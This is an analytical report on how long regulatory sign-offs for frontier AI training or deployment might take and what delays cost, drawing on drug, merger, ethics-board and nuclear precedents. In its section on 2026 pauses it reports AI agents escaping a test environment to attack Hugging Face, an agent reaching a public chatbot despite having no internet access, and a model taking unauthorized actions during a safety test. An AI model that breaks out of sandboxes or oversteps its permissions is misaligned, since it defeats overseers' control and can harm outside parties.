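China requires approval before launch for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, a company must first pass a security assessment and register the service. The company tests its own model on a large bank of questions, many about political content. Provincial officials check the company's file and the model's answers, then pass the case to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

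Reliable approval times are hard to find. China's older rules on recommendation algorithms give officials 30 working days, about six weeks, to register an algorithm once the file is complete. The Interim Measures set no such limit for the security assessment. The regulator publishes lists of registered services but not the dates the companies applied, so outsiders can't calculate a median approval time.

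Individual cases suggest that a review takes months. In July 2024 the Financial Times described an AI company in Hangzhou whose whole assessment process took months. The company failed the first time without getting a clear reason, asked others in the industry for advice, adjusted its model and passed the second time.

Ernie Bot, the chatbot of the search company Baidu, is the best-known case of a leading model that reached the public late. Baidu presented it on 16 March 2023 and opened it to everyone 24 weeks later, on 31 August. But the Interim Measures had been in force for only the last 16 days of that time. For most of the delay, Baidu was waiting for the government to finish the rules, and it could improve the product in the meantime.

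The regulator has since handled many more cases and had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. But Chinese registration is a weak guide to how long a sign-off on training would delay a model, because it covers services offered to the public. The Interim Measures exempt research and development that does not involve such a service, so a Chinese company can train its next model while it waits for permission to launch the last one.

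### Drug trials, mergers and ethics boards

Older forms of regulation have longer records, and two of them use the same 30-day period.

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an application with the results of laboratory and animal studies, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. If it does, the company has to answer the FDA's objections, and the FDA has another 30 days to reply to a complete answer. A company that is put on hold once can therefore lose 60 days to review, plus the time it needs to fix the problem.

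This is the best comparison for a sign-off before pretraining. In both cases, specialists use evidence from earlier and smaller tests to judge a plan for something nobody has tried. The FDA has an advantage, though, because drug companies know which studies it expects, while AI developers and their reviewers would still be working that out.

Large mergers in the United States also face a 30-day waiting period. The companies notify two agencies, which can let the period run out or ask for much more information through a "second request". The companies then cannot close the deal until 30 days after they supply the information. In the 2022 fiscal year, the agencies made second requests for 47 of more than 3,000 reported deals. The law firm Dechert, which tracks significant merger investigations of this kind, has found that they last around 11 or 12 months on average.

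Merger review is quick for most companies because most mergers are routine. But each new generation of frontier models is meant to do things that no earlier model could, so a larger share of models than of mergers would probably need the longer kind of review.

The time ethics boards take to approve research on human subjects can vary widely, even for the same study. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) submitted one low-risk study to the boards of 43 American clinics for veterans (*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*). Approval took a median of 286 days, with the fastest board taking 52 days and the slowest 798. One board decided that the study needed no review, and another rejected it as too risky.

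The boards all reviewed the same study, so most of the variation must have come from the boards themselves. The figures are old, and since 2020 federal rules have required a single board for most government-funded studies of this kind. The figures are still a warning for AI, because a new board with no settled standards could easily be as slow as the slower boards here.

### Nuclear licensing

Reviews of nuclear reactors can take years. In March 2008 the utility Southern Nuclear applied for a license to build and run two new reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted it in February 2012, almost four years later, partly because the reactors' designer was still revising the design. The commission approved the final version only in December 2011. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on new reactors faster, but his deadline still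 allows 18 months, or about 78 weeks.

A frontier model would not need four years of review under any current proposal. Reactors run for decades at a fixed site, and the commission has to examine the ground, the building and the emergency plans. The comparison with reactors would be more relevant if a law required developers to prove that a model is safe to a very high standard, because nobody yet knows how to do that.

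In the most ambitious version of the AI Futures Project's proposal, outside assessors would estimate each company's contribution to existential risk, and the government might set a limit of 1% a month. The project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but it thinks developers might find even the 1% limit extremely hard to meet. It also expects the scheme to need more preparation than its other proposals, and it warns separately that companies would put pressure on the assessors. Such reviews would cover a period of a company's work, so they might not happen once per generation.

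### Why some reviews take much longer

Many slow reviews start with an incomplete file. The FDA's second 30-day period begins only when it has a complete answer, and China's limit of 30 working days also depends on complete documents. An applicant who doesn't know what to submit can therefore wait much longer than 30 days. Developers could avoid some of this delay by agreeing with the reviewers on the contents of the file before training ends.

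Requests for more tests could also lengthen a review. A regulator's demand for more information, called a second request, turns a one-month merger review into one that lasts most of a year. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 suggests the same could happen with AI, because a more capable model may need experiments that nobody has built yet.

Reviewers may also have a queue. Suppose one team reviews one model at a time, each review takes exactly four weeks, and models arrive at random. The average wait before a review begins is

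*S* × *ρ* / (2(1 − *ρ*))

where *S* is the length of a review and *ρ* is the share of the year in which the team is busy. With six models a year, the team is busy for 24 weeks out of 52 and the average wait is under two weeks. With nine models the wait is four and a half weeks. With twelve it is 24 weeks, although the team still has four free weeks a year.

The wait grows so quickly because a busy team has little spare time to catch up after several models arrive together. AI companies do release models in bunches, as when OpenAI and Anthropic both released one on 5 February 2026. A second team would shorten the queue considerably, but it would need experts whom the developers also want to hire. CAISI does have experience, having completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

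Appeals can add months after the reviewers have finished. A developer might challenge a refusal in court, and opponents of a model might challenge an approval if the law let them. In nuclear licensing, outsiders can ask for a hearing before the commission grants a license. Amodei wants an administrative process for government decisions to block a model. Each step of that process would need a deadline to keep the total time short.

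### Time for review, repair and refusal

The delay after a developer submits a model can have three causes, and only one is the speed of the reviewers:

- Review is the time the reviewers need to say yes or to list what is wrong.
- Repair is the time the developer needs to fix those faults.
- Refusal means that the reviewers say no, and the model may never go ahead.

Suppose reviewers take four weeks and find that the model's security is too weak. The developer spends six weeks fixing it, and the reviewers need one more week to check the result. The developer has waited 11 weeks, but review took only five of them, and hiring more reviewers would not shorten the six weeks spent on the fix.

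Anthropic is delaying its next model by six weeks to give researchers time to develop new protections, and Amodei could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The delay involves no outside review, so it indicates how long a developer expects a serious round of improvements to take, not how long a reviewer would need to approve them.

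It would also be wrong to attribute all repair time to the approval rule. The rule adds no repair time if the developer would have found and fixed the fault anyway. If the developer would have gone ahead without fixing the fault, the extra weeks come from a higher safety standard, which a law could impose without requiring a sign-off.

A refusal has no fixed length. A board that refused a training run might allow a new application after a few months, or it might wait for a scientific advance that nobody can predict. Anthropic held back Mythos for months, but this was closer to a refusal than to a slow review, because the company had already tested the model and chose not to release it.

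### Estimates in weeks

The estimates below run from a complete file to the reviewers' first answer. They leave out repair, refusal and appeals.

| Estimate | Length | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 week | The usual access for AISI, CAISI, METR and SecureBio before releases in 2025 and 2026 | Reviewers know the developer well, and existing tests are enough |
| Middle | 4 weeks | METR's access to GPT-5, the EU code's 20 business days, and the 30-day periods for American AI models, drug trials and mergers | Reviewers need some new tests but have no queue |
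| High | 13 weeks | The 90-day review that the White House considered | Reviewers ask for more tests, or several models arrive together |

The low estimate has the most direct evidence, but all of it comes from tests that did not end in a decision. A board that wanted to understand the results would struggle to finish in a week unless its staff had followed the training. Several independent sources support four weeks, but most are time limits or recommendations, and the American government's two reviews in 2026 were shorter even with repairs included. The high estimate is the least certain because the 90-day review never came into force, though the FDA would also need about 13 weeks for two rounds of review with a month of repairs between them.

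Nearly all the AI evidence concerns finished models, so the estimates apply better to approval before internal deployment than to approval before pretraining. Reviewers of a training plan would have no new model to test, which could save time, but they would have to predict the model's capabilities, and no regulator has practice doing that.

A few reviews would take far longer than 13 weeks. Reviews of contested mergers take around 50 weeks, and the median ethics board in the study by Green and colleagues took 41. Such cases may be rare, but they raise the average considerably. If nine reviews take four weeks each and a tenth takes 50, the median is four weeks but the average is 8.6. A law could limit this risk with a firm deadline, as the American rules for drug trials do. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether the developer may go ahead if the reviewers miss it.

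## When does a review delay the next model, and does the lag grow?

How long a review delays the next model depends on how much slack the developer has. The delays add up over several generations if each training run has to wait for the previous model, because the developer then falls further behind its own schedule every time. The developer stays a fixed number of weeks behind if each run is instead waiting for a new cluster.

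### The delay from a single review

Let *R* be the length of the review and *S* the slack, both in weeks. Slack runs from the day the reviewers have a complete file to the day the developer could start if nobody had to approve anything. The review ends *R* weeks after the file is complete, and without it the developer would start after *S* weeks. The added delay, *d*, is the difference:

*d* = max(0, *R* − *S*)

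The "max" means the larger of the two values. It keeps *d* from falling below zero, because an early approval does not make the chips arrive sooner.

With four weeks of slack, a review of up to four weeks doesn't delay the next model, and a 13-week review delays it by nine weeks. Hiring more reviewers to cut a four-week review to two weeks would therefore save the developer no time, while cutting a 13-week review to 11 weeks would save two weeks.

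Slack can also be negative. Suppose a developer is ready to train on 1 March but cannot complete the file until 22 March. Then *S* is minus three weeks, and a four-week review delays the run by seven weeks.

### How much slack is real?

Clusters take many months to build, but some of the most important evidence for a review arrives late in that time or after it.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a well-documented example because members of the team discussed it in a company podcast. According to the summary notes in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, the project began about two years earlier, when OpenAI knew that a large new cluster was coming. The team spent about a year preparing the run. For the last six to nine months of that time, the model's designers and the computing system's designers worked closely together. The team also did "a number of very large de-risking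 runs" (quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the same podcast), which were trial runs meant to expose problems before the main one.

A board could have spent several months reading those plans and trial results without delaying anything. But it could not have reviewed the final training recipe (the exact data, settings and code) before the run began, because the team kept changing things during training. Some of those changes helped more than they expected. One team member said they "almost always" launch a run with many unresolved issues. After this run had started, they also traced a set of puzzling faults to a rare bug in PyTorch, a widely used software library.

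A board that insisted on approving a final recipe would therefore have had to wait until the run ended. It would be more practical for the board to approve a range, such as a maximum amount of computation, a list of data sources and a set of safeguards. The developer would need further approval only if it wanted to go outside that range.

Results on the previous model can arrive late too. OpenAI very probably began pretraining GPT-6 Astra before it released GPT-5.5. If the file for Astra had needed the last tests on GPT-5.5, it would have been incomplete when OpenAI was ready to start, so the slack would have been negative. Reviewers could have relied on tests of an earlier version of GPT-5.5, but later training might have changed the model's behavior.

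| What the board needs | When it can have it | Slack before pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for the site and its security | During cluster buildout | Months |
| Research plan and results of trial runs | In the months before the run | Weeks or months |
| Final tests of the previous model | Around its release, perhaps after the next run could start | Little, none or negative |
| Final training recipe | At the start of the run or during it | None |

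Reviewers can limit the delay by starting on early material before the file is complete. If a four-week review consists of three weeks on early material and one week on late material, only the last week has to come after that point, unless something in the late material forces the reviewers to reopen the earlier part.

Nobody can plan this exactly, because the slack is uncertain. The expected finishing date for GPT-4.5's training was at first about two years away, and came closer as engineers fixed problems. Cluster dates slip, which gives reviewers more time if they have already started.

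Uncertainty adds delay even when the average slack is long enough to cover the review. Suppose a review always takes four weeks, and the slack is equally likely to be two weeks or six, for an average of four. The review then causes a two-week delay half the time and no delay the other half, so the average delay is one week. The developer cannot save the spare two weeks from one generation for another.

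### Slack before internal deployment

Approval before internal deployment has less slack, because staff could start using the new model as soon as it is trained. The main way to create slack is to test unfinished versions of the model, called checkpoints, while training continues.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule of this kind. The developer would regularly save checkpoints and send an auditor a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version. Staff could use a checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue throughout.

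Suppose the wait is 30 days and the developer has submitted a checkpoint for review every week. On the day training ends, staff can start using a checkpoint from about a month earlier, then move to a newer one each week. The wait holds back only the last month of improvement, though that could still be a lot because a model can change considerably in a month of post-training.

Under a different version of the rule, the review period could start when the developer files any checkpoint similar enough to the finished model. Filing a suitable checkpoint 20 days before training ends would then leave only 10 days to wait afterward. Somebody would have to judge what counts as similar enough, and the developer would benefit from a loose standard.

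### Why outsiders find slack hard to check

A developer can announce a delay without showing how much work it held up, as Anthropic did with its six-week pretraining delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". A commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would have used the time and chips for post-training anyway.

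If Archimedes is right, part of the six weeks was slack, so the added delay was less than six weeks. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. Neither offered evidence about the schedule, and an outsider would need to see Anthropic's plans for its chips to settle this. Under a law requiring approval, developers that complain about delays from approval would likewise have to show when they could have started, as well as when the approval came.

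### Absorbed, constant and accumulating lag

The delay from one review can affect later generations in three ways:

- Absorbed: if *S* is at least as long as *R*, then *d* is zero and every run starts on time.
- Constant: if *d* is above zero but each run waits for its own new cluster, every run starts *d* weeks late. The builders finish the next cluster on the same date whether or not the last run was late, so the delay does not carry over.
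- Accumulating: if each run can start only when the previous model is ready, every delay pushes back all later runs. After *n* generations the lag is *n* × *d*.

The accumulating case also lowers the developer's pace. Let *T* be the normal interval between generations. With the review, each generation takes *T* + *d* weeks, so the pace as a share of the original is

*T* / (*T* + *d*)

The table shows what happens if a developer normally starts a generation every 26 weeks and each review takes six.

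| | 6 weeks of slack | 4 weeks of slack | No slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added delay per generation | 0 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Lag after four generations, if each run waits for its own cluster | 0 weeks | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Lag after four generations, if each run waits for the previous model | 0 weeks | 8 weeks | 24 weeks |
| Pace, if each run waits for the previous model | 100% | 93% | 81% |

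Four generations normally take 104 weeks. In the accumulating case, they take 112 weeks with four weeks of slack and 128 with none. A developer without slack is then almost a full generation behind its original schedule. Its pace stays at 81% of normal, but the lag grows by six weeks each generation.

Real schedules can fall between the constant and accumulating cases. Suppose the previous model is normally ready *b* weeks before the next cluster. A late model then has *b* weeks to spare before it holds up the next run, and the lag after *n* generations is

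*d* + (*n* − 1) × max(0, *d* − *b*)

If *b* is at least as long as *d*, the lag stays at *d*. If *b* is zero, the lag is *n* × *d*. With a six-week delay and four spare weeks between the model and the cluster, the lag is 6, 8, 10 and 12 weeks over four generations. Without the spare weeks, it would reach 24 weeks.

These figures assume that every review takes the same amount of time. annawang expects the waiting time to increase because some problems in more capable models, such as those that appear in long tasks or in large groups of agents, are harder to find quickly. If the added delays were 2, 4, 6 and 8 weeks, the total lag after four generations would be 20 weeks instead of 8.

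### Which case fits current development?

GPT-4.5 looks like a case where the lag stays constant. OpenAI planned it around a new cluster, and a delay to the previous model would not have changed when the chips arrived.

But a developer does not always have a new cluster for each generation. If two training runs use the same chips, the second has to wait until the first has finished, so delaying the first also delays the second, even if the first model is not used to build the second. A new cluster, or a new building at an old site, can let the second run start without waiting for the first.

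AI help with research, such as other models supervising Astra's training, is a second link between generations. METR has studied how much this help speeds up work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times.

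METR attributes 80% of this acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, because Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to give its faster researchers more chips for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the next generation depends less on the previous model and more on chip supply, which a review does not affect.

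On either estimate, AI now helps researchers enough that some delay carries over to the next model. But researchers who cannot use the newest model still have an older one, so they work more slowly instead of stopping. The full accumulating lag, *n* × *d*, therefore overestimates the lag from a rule that only restricts use of the newest model.

### Häggström's 84 days

Häggström's estimate of 84 days adds up six waits of 14 days each, with no slack to absorb any of them. This total doesn't depend on the interval between generations, but the effect on pace does. Development would run at 93% of its pace without reviews if generations were otherwise 26 weeks apart, and at 80% if they were eight weeks apart.

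Häggström chose assumptions that make the delay as long as possible. He assumes six generations remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, though he thinks this may be a gross overestimate, and fewer generations would mean fewer waits. He also assumes there is no "technological overhang", a stock of unused improvements that lets a developer move faster once the wait is over.

Anthropic's rule allows research to continue with older models, so his assumption of no progress during the wait is far too strong. The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does. During a wait of *R* days, researchers using the old model do work that would take *R*/*k* days with the new one. The loss is therefore

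*R* × (1 − 1/*k*)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets research back seven days, and six waits set it back 42. Häggström's figure of 84 days would be right only if *k* were infinitely large, meaning that research with the old model is worth nothing.

A doubling is probably too much for one generation. The doubling that METR measured covers a period in which Anthropic released several models, and METR does not attribute all of it to AI. Chips also limit the gain, because researchers need them to test their ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

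labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If a new model doubled the total labor done by people and AI while the supply of chips stayed the same, progress would be 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. Each 14-day wait would then delay progress by about four and a half days, and six waits would delay it by 27 days.

These figures depend on how much each model helps, and later models may help much more than current ones. But they are a reason to treat 84 days as an upper limit for six waits rather than a forecast. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated a 14-day wait in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found a total delay of 37 days, again because research continues with the best model already in use.

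The calculation stops working when the wait is longer than the interval between generations. Under the AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month rule, a developer with a new generation every 26 weeks would always have at least one newer model that it could not use for research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also discusses a "freeze", which bars all models above a set capability level from AI research. A freeze has no end date, so the lag grows for as long as it lasts. In both cases, comparing the speed of research with and without the rule makes more sense than counting days per generation.

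### What a later start can recover

A training run that starts late can use better methods, and sometimes better chips, so the developer can recover part of the delay. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues explored this idea in 1999 in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, which considers a scientist with a fixed budget for a computer and a very long calculation to run. The paper assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

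If computer speed doubles every 18 months, a calculation that takes 40 months on today's computer would finish on the same date if the scientist waited about two years and then bought a faster one. A calculation that takes less than 26 months (18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2) is best started immediately, because computers don't improve fast enough to make up for the lost time.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied similar reasoning to AI. Their paper is the source of Epoch AI's 1/*g* ceiling, which is also a break-even length: waiting pays off only for longer runs. The result depends heavily on what improves:

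- With better chips alone, the break-even length is 3.6 years.
- With better chips and better algorithms, it is 1.2 years.
- With growing budgets as well, it is 6.5 months.
- If the developer can also add new chips during the run, it is 10.2 months.

Growing budgets matter less in the last case because the developer no longer has to wait in order to benefit from them.

Recent frontier runs take roughly three to six months, which is shorter than Epoch AI's later estimate of 8.6 months. Waiting therefore still delays the model, but by less than the full wait.

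The amount of catch-up follows from the same model. Suppose a run would take *L* years if it started today. If it starts *d* years late, each day of training is worth e^(*gd*) times as much, so the developer can reach the same result in *L* × e^(−*gd*) years. The time it saves is

*L* × (1 − e^(−*gd*))

For a short delay, the share recovered is roughly the length of the run, *L*, divided by the break-even length. With a break-even length of 8.6 months, that is about 35% for a three-month run and 70% for a six-month run. The table gives exact figures for a six-week delay, using Epoch AI's rates of progress for algorithms and chips.

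| What improves during the six weeks | *g* | Recovered in a 3-month run | Recovered in a 6-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and chips | 1.40 | 1.9 weeks | 3.9 weeks |
| Algorithms only | 1.10 | 1.5 weeks | 3.1 weeks |
| Chips only | 0.30 | 0.4 weeks | 0.9 weeks |
| Neither | 0 | 0 weeks | 0 weeks |

The row for algorithms only is the best one for estimating the effect of a sign-off, because a developer waiting for approval has usually already installed its chips, and those don't get faster during the wait. On that basis, a six-week delay would make the model about three to four and a half weeks late.

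The developer could also keep the run at its original length. The model would be the full six weeks late, but the better algorithms would improve it as much as about 14% more computation would.

A developer can also make up lost time by using more chips. Training divides well among many chips, so Sevilla and colleagues expect developers that rent them to wait and then train briefly on a larger number. After a six-week delay, a developer would have only seven weeks to finish a 13-week run on time. Without better algorithms, that would take nearly twice as many chips, and few developers could find a second cluster as large as their biggest one.

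Catch-up also limits how much the lag accumulates. If algorithms kept improving at the usual rate whatever happened to the models, a run that started 12 weeks late would benefit from 12 extra weeks of research, including the research done during earlier delays. With three-month runs and no slack, the lag over four generations would be about 6, 10, 14 and 17 weeks, instead of 6, 12, 18 and 24 without catch-up.

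These estimates are probably somewhat high because they are calculated as if developers stop changing their algorithms when a training run begins. But the GPT-4.5 team improved its methods during training. A run that starts on time can therefore use some of the later research, which reduces the advantage of starting late.

Catching up after a delay is not necessarily good for safety. annawang prefers not to block training, partly because a block creates an algorithmic overhang. Researchers keep finding improvements while they wait, and the next run can use all of them at once. This reduces the time the developer loses, but it may make the step from one model to the next larger.

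### When waiting recovers little

Catching up depends on research continuing during the wait. A pretraining run combines work from a long period, perhaps two years for GPT-5.5. If researchers keep working, another six weeks of results can go into the run. If a rule stops all work on more capable models, those results won't exist, and the developer recovers almost none of the lost time.

The same can happen on a smaller scale when a review takes up the researchers' time. If the people who answer reviewers' questions (such as the staff OpenAI sent to Washington over GPT-5.6) also work on improving the algorithms, a long review slows the research that would shorten the next run.

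A rule that keeps the newest model out of research has a similar effect. Suppose algorithms now improve twice as fast as Epoch AI's estimate, in line with the faster progress METR measured. A three-month run that started six weeks late would then recover about three weeks of the delay, instead of one and a half. But if much of the extra speed comes from the newest model, keeping researchers from using it during the wait would remove part of that gain. Approval before pretraining avoids this problem as long as staff can use the previous model while they wait.

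The terms of the approval also matter. If the board approves one exact recipe and bars any changes, the developer cannot use what its researchers learn during the review, so the run starts late and with old methods. If the board instead approves a range of recipes, the developer can add improvements until training starts.

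## What does a delay of some weeks cost in money and competitive position?

A six-week delay to a training run on 100,000 chips costs about $250 million if the chips sit idle, at a rental price of $2.50 per chip per hour. It costs much less if the developer can use them for something else. Delayed sales, or sales lost to a rival, probably cost more than the idle chips. How much of its lead a developer loses depends mainly on whether its competitors have to wait too.

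Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed training twice in 2026. The companies made all four decisions themselves, and no outside board had to approve the restarts. The delays are therefore evidence of what a developer loses when training stops, but not of how long an approval would take.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the autumn, Anthropic decided it wanted better security and alignment before training its next generation of models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision.

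EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that the delay applies only to pretraining, so the rest of Anthropic's research and development, including smaller experiments, can continue. The company wants to use the time to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

*Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving staff into alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens of technical staff had already moved there from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models), and more than 100 others are now following, including several of the most senior people in capabilities research. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed over 18,000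 security issues in its own systems.

Anthropic has not put a price on any of this. The visible losses are a later start for one model and less capabilities work from the researchers who moved. The transfers may be the larger loss, because pretraining can begin in January while the researchers may stay in their new jobs much longer. The late start alone may do little to slow AI progress, since Lifland estimates it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

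### Pauses after AI agents escaped

The other three delays followed security failures. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI then paused training for two weeks in late July. Thompson's timeline dates a pause in Astra's reinforcement learning to 14 to 28 August, but OpenAI was already describing its two-week pause in the past tense on 18 August, so Kahn's date for that pause is more likely.

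OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains what the company stopped:

- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- In its research clusters, it stopped running frontier models on any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.
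- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and had not started it by 18 August.

Smaller training runs and tests continued, and safety research got priority in the move to the more secure systems. OpenAI also slowed work on Astra in August because of the model's possible cyberattack abilities. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

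OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. The one continuing cost it quantified was its new monitoring system, which uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. For a chip that does monitored work all year, that is another 73 days of chip time, more than the 42 days the chip would lose by standing idle for six weeks.

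OpenAI's September pause was shorter. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI announced on 25 September that it had stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore lasted between six and 11 days, depending on how soon after the incident training stopped. A shorter Reuters report in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, probably by mistake for the 20th, and adds that internal use of the models also resumed on 1 October.

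Customers hardly noticed the pause because ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). But OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which the incident happened, and planned a new run with more alignment measures instead. Any work from the old run that the new one cannot reuse is lost, so the model was delayed by more than 11 days. If the old run had been going for three weeks, for example, OpenAI could have lost more than a month.

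Anthropic's earlier pause came after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for "several weeks". Qianlong describes a narrower pause, in which Anthropic froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security since April, which must have slowed product work.

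These three pauses began without warning, and engineers had to find out what had gone wrong while training was stopped. A scheduled review would be less disruptive, because a developer could plan other work for its staff and chips in advance.

### The price of idle chips

A developer that rents chips keeps paying for them when training stops. The bill is

*N* × *p* × 24 × *D*

where *N* is the number of chips, *p* is the hourly price of one chip and *D* is the length of the delay in days. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for Astra's training run. At $2.50 an hour, 100,000 chips cost $6 million a day, or $252 million for 42 days.

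The price of $2.50 an hour is a round assumption. Actual prices depend on the type of chip and the length of the contract, and the cost of a delay changes in proportion. A six-week delay would cost $151 million at $1.50 an hour and $403 million at $4.

A developer that owns its cluster pays no rent, but its chips age even when idle. Epoch AI put the cost of a very large site with its own power plant at $10 billion to $30 billion. If the owner writes that off evenly over five years, six idle weeks waste $230 million to $690 million. These figures are somewhat too high, since buildings and power plants last longer than chips, but they suggest that a delay is expensive even for developers that own their chips.

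Few developers would leave a whole cluster idle. If other work recovers a share *v* of the chips' rental value, the cost of the delay falls to

*N* × *p* × 24 × *D* × (1 − *v*)

The table assumes 100,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each. Two weeks is about the length of OpenAI's summer pause, and four and 13 weeks are the middle and high estimates for a review.

| Length of delay | All chips idle | Other work recovers half the value | Other work recovers nine-tenths |
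|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $84 million | $42 million | $8 million |
| 4 weeks | $168 million | $84 million | $17 million |
| 6 weeks | $252 million | $126 million | $25 million |
| 13 weeks | $546 million | $273 million | $55 million |

The most obvious other use for the chips is serving customers. If a company has more requests than its chips can handle, it can immediately earn money from any chips it frees. Anthropic was probably in that position in May 2026, when it agreed to take over all of Colossus 1. A company that already had spare chips would gain much less.

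Researchers can also use the chips for experiments. These bring in no immediate money, but their results can improve the training run once it starts, so the lab recovers some of the value by catching up later. If Archimedes is right that Anthropic would have used these weeks for post-training anyway, *v* is close to one and the delay wasted very little computing power.

Engineers can't always switch a cluster to other work quickly, though. They may have to change its software and network connections, which is hardly worth doing for a few days. Security rules can also restrict what the cluster runs. During the September pause, OpenAI stopped all inference for its most capable models, so any chips meant for those models could only run older or weaker ones. A rule that requires approval before internal deployment would have a similar effect.

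If a delay is planned, a developer can probably recover at least half of the chips' value by using them for other work. A four-week review would then cost a developer with 100,000 chips at most about $84 million, and a six-week review at most about $126 million. Frontier developers can afford such sums. Even if other work recovered nothing, the six-week cost of $252 million would be about 0.3% of the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed on the stock market on 19 November.

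### Deferred revenue

A new model earns money by attracting customers who would not have paid for the old one, or would have paid less. If it adds *A* dollars of revenue a year, a delay of *w* weeks puts off

*A* × *w* / 52

A six-week delay defers $1.15 billion in revenue for every $10 billion a year that the new model would add. Even if all 100,000 chips stand idle, the deferred revenue exceeds the cost of the idle chips if the model would add more than about $2.2 billion a year. That is a small amount for a leading developer, so deferred revenue is probably the larger cost.

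The developer loses less profit than revenue, because serving customers costs money. If half of the revenue goes on running the model, putting off $1.15 billion of sales costs the developer about $580 million. Better algorithms should also reduce the loss by shortening the delay. If pretraining starts six weeks late, the finished model should arrive about three to four and a half weeks late, which would put off $580 million to $870 million of revenue, before subtracting the cost of serving customers.

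A late release can postpone revenue or permanently reduce it, depending on whether the next release is also late. Suppose a developer plans to release a new model every 19 weeks. If one model comes out six weeks late and its successor is on time, the late model has only 13 weeks as the company's best product, so the developer loses nearly a third of that model's best sales period. If the successor is also six weeks late, both models have their full 19 weeks and the developer gets the money later. In either case, customers who switch to a competitor during the delay may not come back.

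The timing of the loss also depends on what the developer delays. A model takes roughly four to eight months from the start of pretraining to release, so Anthropic's customers would not notice the late start until the spring or summer of 2027. Anthropic's pause on general releases affects sales sooner because it holds back models that are finished or nearly finished. For the next few months, how quickly Anthropic improves its misuse filters will probably affect its revenue more than when it starts pretraining.

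Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but his essay gives no figures. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice.

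### How much of a lead six weeks use up

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six months to a year. He does not explain how he arrived at these estimates, and as a chief executive he has a reason to present the delay as a sacrifice.

Lifland thinks that safety requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is far too short to allow it. GPT-5.5 was released one week after Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, which suggests that the leading American companies are very close to each other. But release dates are only a rough measure, because companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

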